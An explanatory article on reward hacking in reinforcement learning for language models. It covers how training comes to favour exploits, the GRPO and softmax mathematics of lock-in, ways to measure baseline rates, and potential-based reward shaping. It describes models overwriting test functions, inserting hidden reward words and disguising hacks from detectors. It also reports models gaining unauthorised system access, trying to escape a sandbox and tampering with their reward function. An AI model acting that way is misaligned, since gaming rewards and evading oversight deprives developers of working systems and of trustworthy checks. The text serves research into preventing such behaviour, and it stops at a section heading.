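# Shaping exploration in reinforcement learning so that honest solutions are found before exploits

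## How reinforcement learning comes to prefer an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and a training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily for programming and mathematics, where another program can check the answer. This form is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

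The scoring rule usually only approximates what its designer wants. Where the two differ, a model can score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that AI agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or attack the tests themselves.

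Training strengthens only the behaviors the system happens to try, so the order in which it discovers them could determine what it ends up doing. Shaping exploration means arranging training so that the system finds and learns the intended solution before the exploit. Whether this prevents the exploit or only delays it depends a good deal on how much reward the exploit gives.

### A coding task with two ways to score

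Suppose a language model has to write Python code for a programming puzzle and earns reward if the code passes a check by a function called run_tests(). The model can either solve the puzzle or include its own run_tests() in its answer, which overwrites the real one and approves any code. *Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research programme, built an experiment around this loophole using medium and hard puzzles from the practice site LeetCode and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The prompt mentions the function's name in passing but doesn't hint that the model could overwrite it.

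The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy and then scored. The *training reward* is the score that training uses (in the example, whether run_tests() passes), which may differ from what the designer wants (working code). An *honest solution* earns reward by doing what the designer intended, while an *exploit* earns it some other way.

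Some tasks give rewards throughout a rollout. The *return* is the sum of those rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ per step: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A coding answer gets one score at the end. Language-model training also usually sets γ to 1 because it optimises the answer as a whole, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The return for the coding task is therefore the same as the score. A rollout's *advantage* is its score minus the current average.

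### The training loop

Each training step runs through the same sequence. The policy generates a batch of rollouts, and the scoring rule gives each one a reward. The training procedure subtracts an average from each reward to get the advantage, then changes the policy's weights θ (the numbers inside the network) in the direction

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the sampled answer, πθ(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and A the advantage. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the next batch comes from the altered policy.

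The average depends on the method. In group-relative training, whose best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy answers the same prompt many times, and the average is the mean reward of those rollouts. Suppose that of 16 attempts at one puzzle, three solve it, one overwrites the tests and twelve fail, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The mean is 4/16, or 0.25, so the four that passed each get an advantage of +0.75 and the failures each get −0.25. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes these to about +1.73 and −0.58. Either way, the exploit gets the same advantage as each honest solution, because the reward doesn't depend on how an attempt passed the tests.

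If all 16 rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal in that step, whether the rollouts all failed or all used an exploit.

GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token (word fragment) in a rollout, so rewarding an answer that both solves the problem and overwrites the tests reinforces both behaviours. The results in *Steering RL Training* fit this. Before training, Qwen3-4B tampered with the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Within about 80 to 100 steps, exploits outnumbered correct answers in every run that had the loophole and no countermeasure. After training, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. In some runs, answers that did both became less common late in training as pure exploits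 replaced them.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies the same loophole and defines the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. The term has that meaning from here on.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more trouble than it expected getting reinforcement learning to produce any hacking. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. The run_tests() loophole is identical on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behavior, which may partly explain why models learned to exploit it more readily.

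### What training cannot strengthen

The update formula includes only sampled answers, so training does not directly reinforce an exploit or an honest solution that never appears in a rollout. The chance that a behaviour with probability p appears at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p before training is the behaviour's *baseline rate*. With a baseline rate of 0.09% and the 256 rollouts per step of the experiment above, the chance is about 21%. An attempt at tampering would therefore appear in roughly one step in five, which was evidently often enough for training to reinforce it.

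As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, a language model gives every permissible finite answer a probability above zero, but many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples will reveal them. In their comparisons, training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a trained model got 96% right on the first attempt and its starting model got 12%, but both solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts at each. A later model in the same series solved 48 questions for which its starting model had found no correct answer, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could.

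*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which the first eight samples all failed. By the end of training, the policy had answered about 65% of them correctly at least once. Eight samples can easily miss a behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. Training on one prompt also changes the weights used for every other prompt, so skill gained on easier problems can carry over, and so can a habit of cheating. Deng and colleagues include this spillover in their model of how hacking spreads. A behaviour's absence from the first few samples is therefore weak evidence that it will stay absent.

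### When the exploit pays less, the same, or more

Suppose training has found both behaviours, and in a group of 16 rollouts, 15 show the dominant one and one shows the other. If the honest solution gets a reward of 1, the advantage of the single rollout, which is its reward minus the group mean, depends on the exploit's reward.

| Exploit pays | Lone exploit among 15 honest solutions | Lone honest solution among 15 exploits |
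|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | +0.375 | −0.375 |

**The exploit earns less reward than the honest solution.** An example is a program with hard-coded answers that passes only some of the tests, on a task that gives reward for each test passed. The honest solution scores higher whenever it is sampled, so training can favour an early exploit only if the exploit keeps the honest solution from being sampled. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) illustrates this with a policy that has three actions. One gives reward and has already been sampled, a potentially better one has not been sampled yet, and the third gives no reward. Training concentrates probability on the first and overlooks the second. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a similar result for multi-step reasoning. If the starting model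 picks the right step often enough, training favours the correct reasoning throughout. Otherwise, training can drift towards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer only some of the time. Finding the honest solution first should permanently prevent training from favouring this kind of exploit, because any exploit sampled later scores below average.

**The exploit earns the same reward as the honest solution.** The coding task is an example. Deng and colleagues give a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing either the true tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, so exploits and honest solutions both earn 3.5. The zeros in the table mean that once one behaviour dominates, nothing moves the policy back towards the other. Before then, while some rollouts still fail, every success gets a positive advantage, so the more common kind of success is reinforced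 more often.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the resulting feedback. A small early lead brings more samples, which bring more reinforcement and a bigger lead. As a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the update approach zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks with many valid answers, the diversity of its correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks it began by solving 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training the figure was as low as 22. These were all correct solutions competing with one another, with no cheating involved, but the feedback needs only equal rewards. The tendency of a behaviour that training reinforces early to crowd out others that pay as much is *lock-in*, and it is the best reason for thinking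 that order could matter. The mathematics of such competitions will show how large a lead has to be.

Even when an honest solution and an exploit earn the same reward per success, they can earn different average rewards per attempt. Honest code for a hard puzzle often fails, while an overwritten test nearly always passes. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 on average, compared with about 1 for the exploit, so on that prompt the exploit behaves like one with a higher reward per success. This is probably why tampering in *Steering RL Training* could start from 0.09% and still overtake correct answers, which had a head start.

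**The exploit pays more.** Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, set up this case on purpose in the experiments of Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote short texts to order, and the training reward was

(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where the visible part scores the stated task, the hidden part pays for including an arbitrary word such as "silver", and w sets the weight of the hidden part. A text that does everything the prompt asks still scores higher with the word than without it. In one run the word was "Tuesday", in stories about an ancient forest. It appeared in 0.16% of texts at the start and in 47.7% at step 100, and was still climbing. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack without stopping it.

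Mastering the honest task does not prevent the model from learning the exploit here, because once all the honest rollouts score the same, only the exploit's score differs. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. In the idealised group above, this cancels out the size of the bonus, so a single exploit with a higher reward gets an advantage of about +3.9 whether its reward is 1.4 or 1.004. Learning the honest solution first can delay the exploit in this case, perhaps until after training ends, but it is hard to see how it could do more. The experiments are small, though, and their exploit is a single word that the model can easily include, so they may overstate how fast a more elaborate hack would spread.

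### Repairing the reward instead

The order in which a model finds solutions matters only while there is a loophole to find. The alternative to shaping exploration is to close the loophole or correct the reward so that it no longer favors the exploit, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Steering RL Training*, the same model trained on the same puzzles without the loophole ended up hacking about 0% of the time. The US standards agency NIST likewise says that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models do not converge on unintended solutions with high reward. Where such a fix is available, it works better than shaping exploration because the result no longer depends on which solution the model finds first.

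It is hard to fix all of these flaws in time. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It reports that by that spring the company was producing training environments (tasks together with their scoring rules) faster than it could vet them. A person had to review each environment that the automated review flagged, and "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them." In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that included broken tasks as well as reward hacking, and returned them to use only after repair. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, and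 other flaws went undetected.

Anthropic responded to falling behind by repairing more of the flawed training environments, and it suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. In a later assessment of the same events, it hypothesises that updated training environments made biased reasoning less common in its models. To see what unrepaired flaws could do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

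Patching loopholes also has technical limits. Deng and colleagues argue that loopholes get harder to close as environments become more complex and closer to real work, and that adding a hack detector to the reward can push a model to disguise its hacking. A patch can even increase hacking, as happened when Prime Intellect banned words containing the letter "v", which ruled out "silver". The ban made it so hard to improve at the visible task that the hidden reward became easier to learn.

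A developer can still influence what the policy tries, and when, even if a loophole has not yet been found or fixed. *Reward shaping* adds rewards that guide learning towards a goal, and its potential-based form does not change which policy is optimal. A *curriculum*, a deliberate choice and ordering of training tasks, can favour problems that the policy can solve honestly. A *warm start*, supervised training on demonstrations of honest solutions before reinforcement learning begins, makes those solutions more likely from the first rollout. These methods are distinct from "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately steers its own exploration to influence how training changes it.

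## Estimating which solution training will reach first

A developer needs to know which solution training would reach first before trying to make it reach the honest one sooner. Which comes first depends mainly on how often the untrained policy produces each behaviour and how much reward each behaviour earns. In a simple mathematical model that combines these two factors, training often reaches one solution first but ends up with another.

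### A model with three behaviours

Suppose every rollout is an honest attempt, an exploit or a failure. The policy holds a number zᵢ for each behaviour i (its *logit*), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If behaviour i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the policy as a whole earns r̄, then climbing the gradient of the average reward changes each logit at the rate

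dzᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage. The behaviour's probability also appears because a behaviour affects training only when the policy samples it. A common behaviour with a modest advantage can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a rare one with a large advantage.

The research group Geodesic worked through this model with a reward of 0.8 for honest attempts, 1 for exploits and 0 for failures. The 0.8 represents a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while the exploit works every time. These are the pushes on the two logits early and late in training:

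| Mix of rollouts | Average reward | Push on honest | Push on exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% honest, 1% exploit, 89% failure | 0.09 | +0.071 | +0.0091 |
| 99% honest, 1% exploit, no failures | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

Early in training, most attempts fail, so the average reward is low and both solutions beat it. The exploit has the larger advantage (0.91 against 0.71), but the honest solution is ten times as common, so training reinforces it nearly eight times as strongly and it pulls ahead. Once the failures are gone, the honest solution's reward is equal to the average or slightly below it. Only the exploit still has a positive advantage, and it begins to grow more common.

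### Which lead lasts

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved what this model does in the long run. Their proposition holds for any number of behaviours, as long as the rewards are not all equal:

- The probability of every behaviour that earns less than the maximum tends to zero.
- If two behaviours both earn the maximum and one starts out likelier, the ratio between their probabilities keeps rising in its favour.

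The result about ties has a short proof. Let vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ), so that a more likely behaviour has a smaller v. When two behaviours earn the same reward, the gap c between their v's stays constant. As long as some failures remain, both behaviours earn more than the average reward, so both v's shrink. The ratio of the leader's probability to the other's is 1 + c/v, where v belongs to the leader, so the ratio grows as v shrinks.

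Honest attempts outnumber exploits 10 to 1 in the table's starting mix. If both instead earn 1, the ratio grows to 91 to 1 by the time failures have fallen to about 7% of rollouts, and to about 900 to 1 when they reach 0.08%.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the runner-up keeps some share in the limit, but in this model it does not. The updates to the logits sum to zero, so the product of all the v's stays constant. Because the v's of the losing behaviours grow without bound, at least one top earner's v must shrink to zero. Only the leader's v can do so, because every other top earner's v stays above the leader's by a fixed gap.

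The order in which training finds the honest solution and the exploit permanently decides the outcome only if both earn the same average reward per attempt, counting failed honest attempts. When the exploit earns more, finding the honest solution first only delays the exploit. Training eventually drops an exploit that earns less, however early it appeared.

An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues happens to test both parts of the proposition on a language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on example answers that followed three invented rules. Each rule was to answer multiple-choice questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuse later ones. The cutoffs were 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the rules made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples respectively. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 rules both allow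 answering those questions, so they earned equal reward, but the 2025 rule started with a lead of 3 to 1. By the end it accounted for 81% of the answers, a lead of at least 4 to 1. The researchers then switched to questions labelled 2026, which only the 2026 rule allows answering. That rule's share rose to 96%, despite the 2025 rule's earlier lead.

How long an honest lead lasts is far less certain. If we solve the equations numerically from the first row of the table, the honest solution accounts for 97% of rollouts after about 40 units of training time. The exploit's share falls below 0.3%, then recovers and matches the honest solution's share after about 2,000 units. Starting the exploit at 0.1% instead of 1% makes this delay more than a hundred times longer.

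How strongly this supports making exploits rare depends on the update rule. *Natural gradient* ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Under that rule, as Barzdukas and colleagues note, the ratio between behaviours with equal rewards stays fixed. If the honest solution earns 0.8 and the exploit earns 1, the exploit gains on the honest solution from the start and draws level after about 12 units, or about 23 if it starts ten times rarer. Language-model training matches neither rule exactly, because its optimisers rescale the gradient and GRPO rescales the advantages. A developer can use theory to determine whether an exploit will eventually overtake the honest solution, but has to run experiments to find out how long that will take.

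### Why identical runs can end differently

The equations above use exact averages, but real training estimates them from a limited sample of rollouts at each step. Geodesic simulated twenty runs in which two equally rewarded behaviours began equally likely, and would have stayed so under the exact equations. In the simulations, whichever behaviour was sampled more often in the first few steps tended to become dominant, and the runs diverged. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the divergence. With rewards of 0.8 and 1, a few simulated runs reached the exploit from starting points where the exact equations lead to the honest solution, because the policy happened to sample the exploit early.

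Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the expected size of this effect for GRPO. If two solutions earn the same reward, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes in one step by an average of

η · A · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage they share and K the number of rollouts per prompt. A bigger gap makes the gap grow faster. At exact equality the formula gives zero, so only chance can break the tie, and in their small simulations an arbitrary solution took over.

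Sampling also hurts whatever it misses. A softmax policy's probabilities must sum to one, so raising those of the sampled successes takes probability from everything else. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update changes the policy without including a particular rare success. If μ is the chance that a rollout succeeds in any way and τ the chance of the rare success, then with N rollouts per prompt the probability is

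(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Suppose 50% of rollouts earn the reward, but only 1% of rollouts earn it honestly. With two rollouts per prompt, about 49% of groups train the policy without including an honest solution. The figure is 92% with eight rollouts, 72% with 32, and 8% with 256. Very small groups often provide no training signal because all their rollouts score the same, and very large groups usually include an honest solution. Mid-sized groups, which are common because they require less compute than very large ones, are the most likely to train the policy without one.

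Bad luck could in principle also lock in a behaviour that earns less reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) rules this out in the long run for plain softmax updates, proving that they eventually settle on the highest-reward action at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions tie. More aggressive updates have no such guarantee. According to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), natural-gradient training can sample one inferior action so many times in a row that it never samples the others again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) ran such training 100 times at each of three step sizes, on a choice between two actions, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse one. Training could therefore settle permanently on an honest solution over a higher-reward exploit, but only through the same luck that could lock in a lower-reward exploit.

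A neural network also lacks a separate logit for each behaviour. Its behaviours share weights, so learning one can raise or lower another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when exploits gain a larger share of the answers that earn reward. Write H for the average gradient direction that makes exploits likelier, G for the one that makes genuine solutions likelier, N for the one that makes rejected answers likelier, and q for the exploits' current share. The share grows when

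q · ‖H − G‖² + (H − G) · (G − N) > 0

The left-hand term is the familiar feedback in which a larger share grows faster. It is close to zero while exploits are rare, so the other term determines whether their share grows. That term is positive when the changes that turn wrong answers into right ones favour exploits even more than genuine solutions. For instance, a policy might learn to write its own tests before answering, and this habit might help it overwrite the real tests more than it helps it solve the puzzle. If the term is negative, a rare exploit loses share among the rewarded answers, even though its own probability may rise somewhat. Counting exploits before training is not enough to predict which will happen.

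### Planting an exploit on purpose

Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words give the most direct evidence on how much rarity helps. Using a planted word earned a hidden bonus on top of the visible score for the stated task. Each run trained the 1B Llama model for 100 steps with batches of 128 texts. To vary the baseline rate, the company used a bare request for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run.

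| Hidden word | Baseline rate | Expected appearances in the first batch | Steps until half the texts contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the baseline rate above about 1% saves three to five steps. Below 1%, the data hardly support any curve, including the flattening one it describes. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/640, so the rates probably come from 640 texts, in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 texts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

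The other experiments held the word fixed and changed the honest task. The prompts now listed up to nine checks. One asked for a text about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lower case, without commas and with the word "energy" at least twice. The hidden word was "silver". The prompts stayed the same while the company varied how the visible score counted the checks:

| Rule for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
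|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the honest task was impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients. If every text gets the same visible score, only the bonus for the hidden word makes rewards differ, so it supplies the whole learning signal. If the visible scores vary and can still improve, the bonus accounts for less of the difference in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, shrinks its contribution further.

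The ban on the letter "v" sped up the exploit for the same reason. Including "silver" broke the ban, but the penalty was evidently smaller than the bonus.

Instructions in the prompt also had unexpected effects. With no extra instruction, "silver" took off at step 64. It took off at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, perhaps because mentioning them made the model more likely to produce such words. When the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, the word took off at step 51. On a 3B model, the ban on metals again made the word take off sooner (step 53 instead of 66), but with permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, it did not take off within 100 steps.

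These experiments cost under a dollar each and are correspondingly limited. Prime Intellect gives only one step count per condition. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same recipe can reach onset at quite different times, and that the initial exploit rate does not determine when onset occurs. The gap between 47 and 51 steps may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to explain that way.

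The additive reward matters more. The word earns extra reward even in a perfect text, so the exploit never has to displace the honest solution. Under the proposition of Barzdukas and colleagues, the exploit must eventually win in this case. The finding that rare exploits are not safe is therefore good evidence about exploits that earn more reward, but it does not show that an exploit with equal reward would spread from the same baseline. Rare exploits can grow in more realistic tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a set of programming problems was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning.

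### When training makes a rare behaviour rarer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found an apparently opposite result. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key usually opens the chest, but each try fails 20% of the time by chance. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet.

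The researchers controlled how often a player switched at that point in the training games, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for getting out in time. When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. When players switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning cut the small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

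Close to the boundary, the results were nearly all or nothing. The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. A run that learned to switch had picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and it applied the habit even to obstacles where it had hardly ever done so before. Honest methods and cheating could both spread this way.

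What predicted success was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won. With about 10 such groups over the whole run, one run in ten took off. With 35 the odds were even, and with 80 nine in ten took off. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the number before training as

D = Σᵢ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ)

where qᵢ is the chance that one rollout on problem i succeeds by switching, N the group size and r the number of times the problem comes up. Counting groups worked better than counting individual successes, since a second success in the same group adds little. With the same number of rollouts, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 but only one of ten with groups of 256. Showing 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised the number from one to ten of ten.

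With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as many as the count predicted. The researchers repeated the tests under twelve changes to the training recipe. The threshold of 35 shifted with these changes, but successful groups remained the best thing to count. All of these results come from models of at most 85 million parameters in an artificial world.

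The two studies can be compared by converting their rates into expected counts. The word "Tuesday", with a baseline rate of 0.16%, appears about once in five steps when each batch holds 128 texts. Over 100 steps that makes about 20 appearances, even if training never raises the rate. In the puzzles, the switch rate is 1 in 232 decisions, but only 5% of the problems call for a switch, so a run of 102,400 rollouts contains about 5,100 chances and roughly 22 switches. Useful switches are therefore about seven times rarer per rollout than "Tuesday" is per text.

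The puzzles and the keyword experiment also differ in what happens between appearances of the alternative tool or the keyword. In the puzzles, most rewards go to the usual tool, and each one makes the alternative slightly less likely. In the keyword experiment, a story without the word never beats an equally good story with it, so nothing makes the word less likely. The three-behaviour model shows both patterns. The exploit's share shrinks from 1% to below 0.3% while the honest solution is taking over, and recovers only once honest rollouts have no advantage left.

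An honest solution that the policy rarely finds will become even rarer if an exploit already works most of the time. A rare exploit can likewise become rarer if an honest solution is already reliable, but an exploit that earns more reward can come back if the run is long enough to keep sampling it.

### Measuring the baseline

A developer can estimate most of what these forecasts need by sampling from the policy before training starts:

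1. Use the exact setup of the planned run, with the same weights, prompts, tools and sampling settings. Prime Intellect's results show that one added instruction can change how fast an exploit spreads. After a warm start, measure again.
2. Label each rollout by what it does. The useful labels are honest success, successful exploit, attempted exploit and failure.
3. Keep a separate count for every prompt. An average rate of 1% could mean a trace of cheating everywhere or constant cheating on one prompt in a hundred.
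4. Work out the average reward of each approach per attempt, including the attempts that fail.
5. Calculate D for the honest solution and for each known exploit, using the planned group size and number of steps.

The average rewards indicate which solution should win in the end, and the counts indicate which is likely to appear first during training. If both counts are near the threshold, the order will depend on chance, so a single trial run is a poor predictor of the next.

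Rates are hardest to estimate for behaviours that never appear in the sample. If n rollouts contain no exploits, the true exploit rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 rollouts, that is 0.1%. A training run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each has 51,200 rollouts, and about 51 of them would be exploits at that rate. To show that the expected number of exploits in a run is below one, a developer would need an exploit-free sample about three times the size of the run.

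Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this by reading the probability of the rare action directly from the model at each decision, which works for actions as rare as one in 100,000. They could do this because they knew exactly what the action looked like. A coding exploit can take too many forms for anyone to add up the probability of each one.

EleutherAI tried *importance sampling* instead. The idea is to push the model towards exploits, count how often they occur, and correct for the push. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, GPT-OSS-20B, to produce exploits, and used the opening words of the copy's reasoning to start off the original. Each resulting exploit then counted in proportion to

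(probability that the original writes this opening) / (probability that the copy writes it)

Openings that the original would almost never write therefore get almost no weight in the estimate. The estimate is right on average in theory, but it was far too low in practice when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint it gave about 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling found about 3 in 10,000. It became reasonably accurate only after exploits were common enough to count directly.

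The reason is that the openings all steered the model towards cheating on purpose, but most early exploits looked accidental. Among 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5% had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later one. A detector that relies on stated intentions would also miss exploits like these, so the labels should describe what a rollout does.

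The *trend* in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated cases where a type of exploit later passed 10% from cases where it didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to distinguish models that EleutherAI was training on exploits from models it was training on other data. The training was also supervised, with no reinforcement learning. A rising estimate is a reason to look more closely at a run, but a low estimate cannot show that the run is safe.

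### Forecasting growth from the first step

An AI company has used similar mathematics to forecast a large training run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 501 billion parameters and a formula for how reinforcement learning changes its habits. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts, its log-odds L = log(π / (1 − π)) change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

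Here g is the gap between the behaviour's reward and that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group, and κη is a constant that reflects how fast the model learns under the training recipe. Behaviours with a positive g become more common, those with a negative g become rarer, and those with g near zero stay about as common as they were after supervised training. This is the earlier softmax model, simplified to compare one behaviour with all the others combined.

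The factor π(1 − π) makes growth slow at first and fastest when half the rollouts show the behaviour. Prime Intellect saw the same pattern with "silver", which stayed near zero for a while and then rose to appear in half the texts within roughly 20 steps. The hidden reward varied most within two steps of that halfway point. An exploit can therefore look harmless for much of a run and then take over within a small fraction of it.

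Reflection measured π and g before training, from a few dozen groups of scored rollouts, and fitted κη on a single completed run. Its large test was of a companion formula, in which a reward rises in proportion to how much it varies within groups. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the best score that the starting model could reach in several attempts. That result supports the general approach, but the test covered forecasts of rewards, not of individual behaviours.

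The evidence for the behaviour formula itself is weaker. Reflection reports that the formula correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and that the company used it to design filters and reward changes. The habits it names, overuse of templates and unnecessary formatting, are common enough to measure in a small sample. An exploit with a baseline rate of 0.09% would usually not appear in a few dozen groups of 16 rollouts.

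Another drawback of measuring g only once is that its sign can change. In the three-behaviour example, honest attempts earn 0.8 at the start while the alternatives average about 0.01, so g is strongly positive and the formula predicts growth. Once the failures have disappeared, g for the honest solution is negative because the only remaining alternative is the exploit, which earns 1. A forecast from the first step can therefore identify which solution training will reach first. To find out whether that solution will last, a developer has to leave out the failures and compare the honest solution's average reward with the exploit's.

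## Writing shaping rewards that keep the best policy the same

If sampling suggests that the policy will find an exploit first, a developer can reward partial progress towards the honest solution. On a coding task, that might mean a small reward for reading the input correctly and another for solving the simplest case. But the policy may learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the task. For example, an agent rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

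*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged on any task. Its method, potential-based shaping, preserves the ranking of policies. That is an advantage if the honest solution earns the most training reward, and a drawback if an exploit does.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the policy picks an action a in the current state s, and the system moves to a new state s′ and produces a reward R(s, a, s′). The chance of each new state depends only on s and a. In a maze, the state is a position. For a language model, it is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

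The developer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. Training then uses the reward R + F, where

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. By the theorem, for any choice of Φ, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping terms over a rollout that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

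Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the policy enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappears if rollouts end in a state with potential zero, or if they go on forever with γ below 1 and Φ bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

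Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that lacks the potential-based form, there is some decision process in which it changes the optimal policy (Parr, 2024, lecture slides *Shaping*). That process may be nothing like the developer's task. Many other bonuses are harmless on a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. The converse matters when the developer doesn't know the task well enough to check whether a bonus is harmless. Partial knowledge often doesn't help much, because the converse can still hold when the developer knows that some moves between states are impossible (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*).

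### An exploit that survives the shaping

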